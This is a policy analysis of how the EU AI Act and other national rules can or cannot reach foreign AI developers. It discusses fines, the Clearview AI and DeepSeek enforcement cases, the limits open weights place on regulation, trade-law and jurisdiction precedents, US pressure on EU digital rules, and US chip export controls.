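*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must first give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. The EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

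Because the fine is calculated from worldwide turnover, a company with no European sales could receive a very large one, but collecting it is harder. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce a fine through the courts of the member states, which can seize property there, but American courts generally refuse to enforce other governments' fines. The Commission has five years to collect once the decision is final, and each attempt restarts the period, so an unpaid fine can remain a problem for a company that later wants to open a European office.

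The developer's EU representative does not solve this problem. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected providers to have appointed one by August, but under Article 101 the Office can fine only providers, not their representatives. A representative that believes the provider is breaking its obligations must resign and inform the Office, which then loses its local contact.

The table compares a developer that earns a lot in the EU with one that offers its model there for free and owns nothing there. The Act covers both because its definition of a provider includes companies that supply a model free of charge, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 101* notes.

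| Step | What the Commission needs first | Large EU revenue | No EU revenue or assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitments | A developer willing to negotiate | Can end the case cheaply | Has little reason to reply |
| Request to meet baseline duties | Evidence that something is missing | Will usually find it cheaper to comply | Can ignore the request |
| Request to mitigate a systemic risk | An evaluation of the model | Must give access or risk a fine | Can refuse access |
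| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Grounds for thinking it necessary | Loses European customers | Loses users but no income |
| Fine | Proof of an intentional or negligent breach | Has property that courts can seize | Owes a debt that is very hard to collect |

Losing the European market will often be a bigger threat than the fine to a developer with large sales there, as the earlier worked example suggested, but a developer without such sales can ignore both threats.

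### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a facial recognition company in New York, has ignored European fines for years. It copies photographs of people from the web and sells searches of the resulting database, mainly to police forces. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). European regulators could act even if Clearview sold nothing in Europe, because the GDPR also applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people there. The AI Act has no similar rule for models.

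| Country | Year | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the violations continued |

EU countries' fines against Clearview add up to nearly €100 million. In April 2025 the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that the company had not paid any of it. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Clearview did not contest most of the decisions. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator admitted it did not expect to receive its money.

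Several regulators also ordered Clearview to delete Europeans' data. The Dutch authority imposed four orders that would in effect end the company's operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024). But Biometric Update reported that the same authority said Clearview "does not seem to adapt its conduct" after fines.

Clearview had little reason to obey. It said it had never had a contract with an EU customer (IAPP, *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*), so a sales ban would cost it almost nothing. Deleting data could cost much more, and the company argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). A photograph rarely shows where someone lives, so Clearview would probably struggle to remove only British or European faces. A developer told to remove Europeans'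 data from a trained model would have a similar problem.

The regulators had more success with Clearview's users. In 2021 Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used the service unlawfully. The police could not leave the authority's jurisdiction. European regulators have made it hard for Clearview to sell to police forces in Europe, but they have not forced it to rebuild its database.

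The Dutch regulator announced in 2024 that it was looking into pursuing the company's managers personally, and the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria in October 2025 that could lead to prison terms for executives. An executive who wants to travel to Europe might take that risk more seriously than a fine. The AI Act's penalties for general-purpose models apply only to providers, so a developer's executives do not face the same risk under that law.

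### The British ruling on jurisdiction

The UK is the only country where Clearview appealed. In October 2023, a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, had no jurisdiction over the company. The Upper Tribunal reversed this ruling in October 2025, accepting three of the Commissioner's four grounds of appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview's use of the data relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents, and that serving foreign police and government agencies does not take the company outside UK data protection law. The lower tribunal must now decide whether the fine and the enforcement notice were justified.

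Clearview then took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it in the week of 19 October 2026 (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*). The campaign group Privacy International intervened against the company. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), which relies largely on the group's written argument, describes three disputed issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work "relates to" monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International argues that the appeal must fail if the judges find that Clearview itself does the monitoring.

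The Upper Tribunal's decision is the latest ruling on jurisdiction, though the Court of Appeal could still overturn it. If it stands, British data protection law can cover a company with no office or customers in the country. But the decision would establish only that the UK can make the rule. The Commissioner would still have to collect the £7.5 million fine from Clearview, which has no presence in the UK, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft.

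### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers a free chatbot that became popular worldwide in January 2025. Regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany had concerns about how the company handled users' data and tried to restrict the app.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and used for training. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website initially remained accessible. OpenAI, by contrast, had changed its notices after a similar order in 2023. DeepSeek's response suggests that such orders are much less effective against a company that does not depend on Italian customers.

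DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator, which closed a separate case in January 2026 after the company committed to clearer warnings, in Italian, that its answers may be false. Adding a warning costs much less than changing the model or the way the company stores data.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got more cooperation. DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025. People who had already installed the app could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies in China and the United States without consent, and had given users no way to keep their messages out of training. DeepSeek stopped sending the messages to the Chinese company, added an opt-out from training and revised its privacy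 policy. Downloads resumed in April.

The opt-out is the only known change that affected training. It applies to data for future models and did not require DeepSeek to retrain existing ones.

Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop unlawfully sending users' data to China or withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law required the two companies to examine her report but not to agree with it.

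None of these measures stopped people from using DeepSeek's models, because the company had published the weights. Anyone could run a copy without the app, and a copy on a European server did not have to send any data to China.

### Why public weights are hard to regulate

The Commission can order a developer to delete published weights from its own website, but copies may already be on thousands of computers and on hosting sites outside the EU. If the developer charges nothing for the weights, a ban also does not directly reduce its income, although the developer may lose business for its paid services.

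Open weights do help the AI Office evaluate a model, because it can download and test the weights even if the developer refuses access. But the Office might then have good evidence of a danger and no practical way to remove the model.

The AI Act may require little of a foreign developer like DeepSeek, which published its R1 model in January 2025. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, a third of the threshold for systemic-risk models. Because R1 has an open-source licence, DeepSeek would ordinarily need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and no EU representative. Even these duties are not yet enforceable because, according to PPC Land, full enforcement for models that were on the market before August 2025 starts in August 2027.

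### Who becomes responsible for an open model

Suppose a small company in Lyon builds a legal assistant on a foreign model with public weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, the foreign developer normally remains the model's provider. If the developer ignores its duties, the AI Office can't reach it, and the company in Lyon does not take over those duties just by using the model.

This changes if the developer has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including use in products that others intend to sell there. If the company in Lyon sells its assistant in the EU anyway, it becomes the provider of the model. It would then have to summarise training data it has never seen and describe a training run it had no part in, so it would probably choose a different model.

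Not every licence restriction meets this test. Meta's EU exclusion for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 exempted end users of products that contain the models. An American company could therefore build a product on these models and offer it to Europeans, so Meta would probably struggle to argue that it had clearly excluded the EU.

Modifying a model does not by itself make a company a provider unless the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For R1's base model, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. With the chips assumed earlier, running at 40% of their maximum, this would take about 760,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.5 million at $2 an hour. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and 10^23 FLOP for other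 general-purpose models.

Important changes can take far less compute than the one-third limit. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had post-trained to answer questions censored in China. Someone could similarly train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests while staying far below the limit. That person would not become the provider of the altered model, and the original developer could not undo the change.

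The rule still makes sense for ordinary fine-tuning, because a hospital that adapts a model to its own records should not have to document all of pre-training. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

### Acting through intermediaries

A regulator that can't reach the developer may be able to reach the companies that distribute, host or use its model. Apple, Google and the large cloud companies have European subsidiaries and earn a lot in Europe. The developer's European business customers can't easily leave the region.

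The AI Act gives the Commission only part of this power. Article 93 concerns measures by providers, so the Commission can't use it to order an app store to remove an app. The EU's general law on product safety checks, which also applies to AI systems, fills some of the gap. It allows national authorities to have online content removed if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. If the website refuses, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site.

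Cloud companies could do more than remove models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites proposals to make them check customers' identities, keep records and help enforce rules on advanced AI. It also assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or control running models. Fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but this is encouraging only when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside the model, although controls on the surrounding platform may survive.

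Open weights weaken this approach because users can run the models without a large cloud company. A single server with eight high-memory chips can run R1, and smaller models run on a laptop. Ansari also cites the argument that rules aimed only at the largest cloud companies would leave open-weight models ungoverned. In the EU, such rules would still affect most ordinary businesses, which prefer to rent computing and can't risk using a banned model, but they would do little to stop a criminal who already has the weights.

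Even a fully cooperative intermediary has much more control over a model's availability than over its design. An app store can remove a chatbot, and a cloud company can delete the weights, block some customers or put filters around the model. Neither can change what the developer trained the model on. If the weights are open, the cloud company could fine-tune the model to behave differently, but only its own copy would change.

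An intermediary can influence the developer's next model only if the developer wants its business. Business customers are the most promising intermediaries, because they can demand information about training before they sign a contract. Sellers of hiring tools and other high-risk systems will need that information anyway to comply with the AI Act. If enough of them reject a poorly documented model, a developer that sells access to it has a reason to keep better records and perhaps to choose its data more carefully. A developer that earns nothing from European businesses has much less reason to do so, and the restriction then mainly burdens the customers who have to switch.

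## What happens when the developer's own government objects?

An objection from the US or Chinese government can make a European rule too damaging to enforce, even though it doesn't make the rule unlawful. International law gives no government a veto over the conditions that another sets for selling in its market. But the objecting government can threaten tariffs or forbid its companies to comply, and the EU has backed down once in such a dispute after winning in court.

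### Effects on the regulator's territory

The effects doctrine allows a state to regulate conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home. American courts developed it in competition law. The *Alcoa* judgment of 1945 applied the main US competition statute to foreign agreements that were meant to affect American imports and did affect them.

The EU Court of Justice accepted a version of the doctrine in 2017 in a case about the American chipmaker Intel. The European Commission had fined Intel partly over its agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Intel denied the Commission's jurisdiction because the companies had concluded the agreements in China and the chips were sold outside the EU. The Court asked whether the conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU, and found that it would. It considered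 Intel's strategy as a whole, so the small number of Lenovo computers bound for Europe did not matter. Çorlu objects in *Extraterritorial Application of EU Competition Law* that this approach lets EU law reach too far.

A choice of training data would rarely pass the *Intel* test by itself, because the developer still has to finish and release the model, and someone has to use it, before anyone in Europe notices a difference. A model that breaks out of a test and into a European company's servers would be much more likely to pass. However, the AI Act isn't triggered by effects, so the effects doctrine would mainly help to justify a future law.

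### Territorial extension

The legal scholar Joanne Scott separates two kinds of rule that people often call extraterritorial. She calls a rule extraterritorial only if it applies to someone with no relevant connection to the regulating state's territory. Under what she calls "territorial extension", a company has such a connection, for instance because it sells something there, but officials must look at its conduct abroad to decide whether it has complied. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are of this second kind, because a company that sells a model in Europe must document its training even if the training took place in Texas.

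EU courts are fairly willing to accept territorial extension. In the *Zuchtvieh* case (2015), a German exporter wanted to send cattle by road to Uzbekistan. The Court of Justice held that German officials could approve the shipment's departure only if the exporter had planned to meet EU rules on rest and water for the whole journey, including the part outside the EU. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Comparing Extraterritoriality in the EU* quotes Scott's conclusion from the case that EU law has no presumption against such extension. American courts do presume that Congress legislates only for the United States, unless a statute clearly indicates otherwise.

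The EU's judges sometimes limit how far EU law reaches abroad. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), they considered whether a person's right to have search results removed applied to Google's sites worldwide. They noted that countries balance privacy and freedom of information differently, and ruled that the GDPR does not always require worldwide removal. But they left member states free to order it.

Scott's distinction helps describe the AI Act, but it can't show that a particular rule is reasonable. A government could make almost any demand a condition of sale, such as requiring the developer to pay its Californian cleaners a European wage. The government still needs a reason to care about the conduct abroad, and that reason is stronger when a dataset makes a model dangerous to Europeans than when it only makes the model cheaper to build.

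### What trade law allows

The leading trade case on process rules concerns a 1989 US law that barred shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles, which drown in shrimp trawlers' nets. In practice, a country had to require its fleet to use turtle excluder devices, which are escape hatches in the nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), pointing out that the shrimp were the same whichever net had caught them.

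In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body reviewed a US ban on imports of shrimp caught in ways that endangered sea turtles. It held that a country may, in principle, make access to its market depend on how foreigners produce something. It found that the law fell within the treaty exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, and that the United States had a sufficient connection to the turtles because they migrated through American waters.

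The United States nevertheless lost because of how it had applied the law. It had required essentially the same programme whatever the local conditions, and had even refused shrimp caught with the devices if the exporting country lacked certification. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no comparable effort with the four complainants. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that were comparably effective and opened talks with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the revised version, but the Appellate Body upheld it in 2001.

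On these criteria the AI Act does reasonably well. It applies the same duties to France's Mistral AI as to OpenAI, and a developer that rejects the Code of Practice can show that its own methods are adequate. Its weak point is the lack of a procedure for accepting compliance with a comparable foreign law, such as California's SB 53, as a substitute.

But *US–Shrimp* was about goods, and a model offered through an API looks much more like a service. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, which requires a country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones only in sectors it has listed. The EU listed computer services in the 1990s, and lawyers would have to decide whether a chatbot counts as one. Downloaded weights are even harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether a digital file is a good or a service.

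The exceptions for services also differ. They don't mention natural resources, but they cover public morals, health, privacy and safety, which suit AI better. In a 2005 dispute over online gambling, the Appellate Body accepted that the United States could restrict foreign betting sites to protect public morals, but faulted it because American law seemed to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races. The EU would face the same problem if it enforced its training rules against American developers and overlooked similar breaches by European ones.

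No WTO case has tested whether two chatbots count as "like" services when they give the same answers but were trained on different data. A ruling is unlikely soon, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A government that dislikes the EU's AI Act has quicker ways to object than a WTO dispute.

### The EU and foreign airlines

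In January 2012 the EU began to charge airlines for carbon dioxide. Airlines had to hold an allowance for every tonne they emitted on flights to or from EU airports, including emissions outside European airspace. On a flight from San Francisco to London, about 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. Airlines received most allowances free at first, and the EU could exempt incoming flights from countries with equivalent measures.

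An American airline association and three airlines sued in London, and the English court referred the case (C-366/10) to the EU Court of Justice. The airlines and their association argued that the EU was regulating the airspace of other countries and the high seas. The Court rejected this argument in December 2011. It reasoned that the charge applied only to aircraft physically at an EU airport, where the EU has full jurisdiction, so the EU could take into account what the aircraft had emitted elsewhere. This is territorial extension in Scott's sense, and the judgment is the best precedent for the AI Act's approach.

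Foreign governments did not accept the result. More than 20 of them, including China, India, Russia and the United States, met in Moscow in February 2012 and agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission. Airbus complained that China was also holding up orders for Airbus aircraft, and it joined European airlines in asking European leaders to find a compromise.

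In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe, saying it wanted to give the UN's aviation agency time to agree on a global scheme. Two weeks later President Obama signed a law that let his transport secretary forbid American airlines from complying with the charge. The agency adopted a scheme in 2016, though a weaker one based on offsetting. The EU has repeatedly extended the exemption, including in 2023, when it moved the end date to the end of 2026.

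### The United States and Chinese auditors

American law requires a public board to inspect the auditors of every company listed on a US stock exchange, including foreign ones. China, citing state secrets and its sovereignty, refused for more than a decade to let the board fully inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, listed in New York, admitted inventing about $300 million of sales.

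Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act in December 2020. The law barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. This put more than 200 Chinese companies at risk of delisting.

In August 2022 China signed an agreement giving the board access. More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the work of two audit firms, and in December the board announced that it had received complete access for the first time. It found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it examined. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, had announced that they would leave the New York exchange, which put their papers out of the inspectors' reach.

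### Why the outcomes differed

| | Airlines | Auditors | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator demanded | Payment for emissions, mostly abroad | Access to audit papers | Documents, access to models and lower risks |
| What it could withhold | Use of EU airports | Use of US stock exchanges | Sales in the EU |
| Who else would suffer | Travellers, European airlines and Airbus | American investors in Chinese shares | European users of American models |
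| Who objected | More than 20 governments | China | Mainly the United States |
| Outcome | EU suspended the charge for intercontinental flights | China granted access | Undecided |

The regulator's vulnerability to retaliation probably mattered most. China could hurt Airbus, so part of European industry lobbied for a retreat. In the audit dispute, China had no equally good target, and its companies wanted to stay listed in New York. The American threat to delist them was also more credible because Congress had set the deadline by statute. Under the AI Act, the Commission decides case by case whether to restrict a model, so a foreign government can lobby before each decision.

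The demands also differed. China had to let inspectors read audit papers, but the companies did not have to change their business. The AI Office's requests for documents are similar, and a foreign government would find it harder to organise a coalition against them than against a charge on its airlines. But if the United States forbade its developers to answer, the EU would have to threaten to remove models that its own hospitals and banks use, which is closer to the position it was in with Airbus.

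### American pressure on EU digital rules

The US government has attacked EU digital rules repeatedly since 2025, but it has seldom aimed at the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

| Date | American step | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Letter from the US mission to the EU | The AI Act's Code of Practice, then in draft |
| August 2025 | Threat of tariffs and limits on chip exports | Digital taxes, content rules and competition rules |
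| August 2025 | Warning to American technology companies | Content rules and weaker encryption |
| December 2025 | Threat of fees or restrictions on European service companies | Digital rules in general, after a fine on X |
| December 2025 | Visa bans on a former EU commissioner and four campaigners | Content rules |
| June 2026 | Threat of a 100% tariff | Digital services taxes |
| July 2026 | Request by lawmakers for a trade investigation | Content and competition rules |
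| July 2026 | Threat of new tariffs | A fine on Google |

The letter of April 2025, which urged the Commission not to adopt the Code in its draft form, is the clearest objection to the AI Act itself. Vice-President JD Vance had warned more broadly at a summit in Paris that February that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.

The tariff threats were mostly about other laws. In August 2025, President Trump wrote that foreign digital taxes and regulations "are all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*). His June 2026 threat concerned only taxes, which the EU-US trade agreement does not cover. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, reports that the EU did not give way.

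In July 2026, American lawmakers asked Trump for an investigation under Section 301, a statute that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. They named the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and the Digital Services Act, which covers online content (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). A few days later, Trump promised new tariffs on the EU over a fine of about $1 billion on Google (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU in retaliation for US$1 billion*, 2026). The fine can't have been for a breach of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, because the Commission did not yet have the power to enforce them.

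The visa bans were about online speech. The State Department alleged that Thierry Breton, the former commissioner, and four people from groups that campaign against hate speech and disinformation had pressed American platforms to censor Americans. Breton had also been responsible for the AI Act, but the department's complaint was about the Digital Services Act. The threat against European service companies had slightly more to do with AI, since the US trade representative named Mistral AI as one of the nine companies.

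### Laws against compliance

The warning of August 2025 could matter more for AI than the tariffs. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told large technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. He specifically mentioned companies that apply one policy everywhere because it is simpler. If the agency took the same view of AI models, it would penalise developers for applying EU rules worldwide, which is the de facto Brussels effect. A developer could still follow those rules in Europe but would have a reason to make a separate version for that market.

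A US Senate bill from March 2025 would forbid many American companies from complying with the EU's directive on human rights and environmental checks in supply chains. The bill doesn't cover the AI Act, but a similar one could.

The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies such as Total left Iran anyway because they could not risk losing access to American banks and customers. A similar American law against complying with EU AI rules would probably work better, since it would apply to companies whose headquarters, staff and largest market are in the United States. These companies would be more likely to leave Europe than to defy their own government. The AI Office would then have kept non-compliant models out of Europe without changing how the companies trained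 them.

### Whether the EU changed course

The Commission has shown little sign of retreating on general-purpose models. It published the Code of Practice in July 2025, after the American letter and about ten weeks late, but the Code's main requirements were in place. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on schedule, and it began using them on American companies within weeks.

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. American pressure may have contributed, but other reasons were enough to explain the delay. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and several member states had been slow to appoint authorities. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The same amendments also added the ban on systems that produce non-consensual sexual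 images, which the EU would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to please Washington.

Pressure had clearer effects elsewhere. In the August 2025 joint statement on the trade deal, the EU promised to address American concerns about the supply-chain directive, and it later narrowed that law considerably. It made no such promise about the AI Act. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a competition fine on Google for several days after its trade commissioner raised concerns, then fined the company €2.95 billion. Canada, which depends far more on American trade than the EU does, cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

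This record doesn't show how the EU would behave if it had to fine an American developer or withdraw its model. The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first real test. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) describes this as a stronger counterweight to the president on trade and technology. It makes a law against compliance less likely, but Trump can still threaten tariffs under existing statutes.

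### The same dispute between American states

American states have argued about this too, and again the leading case concerns farm animals. California bans the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in less than 24 square feet each, wherever the farm is. California raises almost no pigs, so nearly all the cost falls on farmers in states such as Iowa.

The farmers argued that the ban violated the "dormant Commerce Clause", the principle that states may not unduly interfere with interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law. Cuts from one pig go to many states, they said, so the industry could not easily raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it controls how people in other states produce something. Companies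 that choose to sell in a state must normally follow its rules.

The decision was closer on a second test, under which a court may strike down a law if its burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Five justices thought the farmers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought courts could still apply the test. The farmers lost because one of the five, Justice Barrett, did not think judges could weigh money against moral objections to small pens. A developer challenging a safety law might do better or worse, because a court can at least try to estimate how many injuries or unfair rejections the law would prevent.

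In April 2026 xAI used both arguments against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The company claimed that complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining the Grok model", possibly by changing the weight given to different training data. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the burden of what might be nationwide model retraining far outweighed the law's speculative local benefits.

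After *Ross*, the retraining argument is weak as a claim about territory. It is stronger as a claim about burden, but "constraining" the model might require only a filter for users in Colorado. xAI's better argument was that the law protected Colorado residents wherever they dealt with an AI system. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes the company's claim that the law therefore regulated transactions entirely outside the state. *Ross* did not approve laws of that kind, because California's ban applied only to pork sold in California.

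The courts apparently never decided the point. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being, and Colorado had repealed it by July (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). The Justice Department had joined the case on xAI's side, but only to argue that the law forced companies to discriminate by race and sex. It made no argument about interstate trade.

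xAI has had less success against other states. A federal court refused to suspend California's law on training data summaries, and Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, reported in April that an appeal was pending. In September another judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* shows that he relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and did not assess whether its free speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI has appealed. The federal government had supported the company in this case too, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*.

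### Federal pre-emption

Congress can end such disputes by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. It has tried several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill, but negotiators took it out, as the journalist Jones reported.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

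The proposal most relevant to development choices is a June 2026 draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

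The draft divides the subject sensibly. The Carnegie Endowment's (2025) review of past pre-emption laws finds that justifying one usually requires both conflicting state laws and an industry that forms a national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Pre-training meets the second condition because a developer runs it once for all its customers, whereas a hiring tool's behaviour can differ from state to state at little cost.

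Congress has not passed a general pre-emption law, so states can still regulate development within the limits courts set. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters supported AI safeguards in the midterm elections and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Any new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

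### Who should decide

The regulating state can argue that its own residents bear the risk. Someone in Lyon who loses a job application to a biased model, or whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted cyberattack, had no vote in the country where the developer trained the model. If the developer's government has chosen not to regulate, only the regulating state will protect that person. The developer can also choose to stay out of Europe. The United States relied on similar reasoning when it demanded Chinese audit papers to protect American investors.

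The developer's government can answer that its citizens have no vote in EU elections. A rule that changes pre-training can change the model Americans use at work, and may slow an industry on which their jobs and security depend. Their government can inspect the data centres and question the engineers, so it may also be better placed to judge which risks are real. If 20 countries each attached conditions to training, a developer might have to meet the strictest condition on every point, a combination no electorate would have chosen.

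Neither side has been consistent. The United States objects to EU rules that reach beyond Europe, while using its own export controls on chips to govern what companies do in other countries. *The European Union experience of extraterritoriality* finds that the EU appeals to the limits of jurisdiction but stretches the idea of territory to justify its own rules.

The objection that a foreign rule interferes with self-government is much weaker when the rule's effects stay in the regulator's market. Americans lose nothing if the EU requires a filter for European users, but if it requires a different dataset for everyone, it needs a better reason, such as a danger that no filter can contain once the weights are public.

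Governments would remove part of the conflict if they recognised each other's rules, as the United States had to recognise other countries' turtle protection programmes. The EU could accept a risk assessment that a developer had prepared under American federal law, if the law was strict enough and someone checked the results. The United States currently has no such federal law.

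## Can control over chips reach choices that market rules cannot?

Chip controls can limit how much computing a foreign developer uses, even if it sells nothing in the country that imposes them. A Chinese company with no business in Europe can ignore the AI Act, but it still needs chips, and the best ones depend on American designs, software or machinery. The United States relies on chip controls most, mainly against Chinese developers. So far no government has used them to require safer training methods.

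### How American law follows a chip

The current controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports of advanced computing chips to China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). Exporters need a licence for shipments the rules cover. Because this duty falls on the seller, the US government can enforce it without any power over the developer that wants the chips.

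Factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips, and a shipment from Taiwan to China need not pass through the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to such goods because of the technology behind them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the exporter has to work through four questions:

1. Is the item on the control list? The list covers advanced AI chips and computers that contain them.
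2. Does it come from American technology? It does if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also does if the factory, or any equipment essential to production or testing, is itself such a product.
3. Does the exporter know that the item is going to a covered destination? The 2024 version named groups of countries, and also covered companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they were. The scope is now worldwide.
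4. Does this shipment need a licence? American law now applies to the item, but the answer still depends on the type of chip, the destination, the buyer and the use.

Suppose a Taiwanese factory uses an American etching machine to make AI chips for a developer in Beijing. Neither company is American, but the machine satisfies the second condition, so the factory needs a licence. It has good reason to obey because it can't easily replace its American machines and software. The AI Act requires a closer connection with the regulating state, since it applies to companies that choose to sell in Europe.

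### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not import. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators that start serving such customers later also need a licence, and those that were already serving them have 90 days to get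 one.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips. Data centres that operate as a single system count toward the same total.

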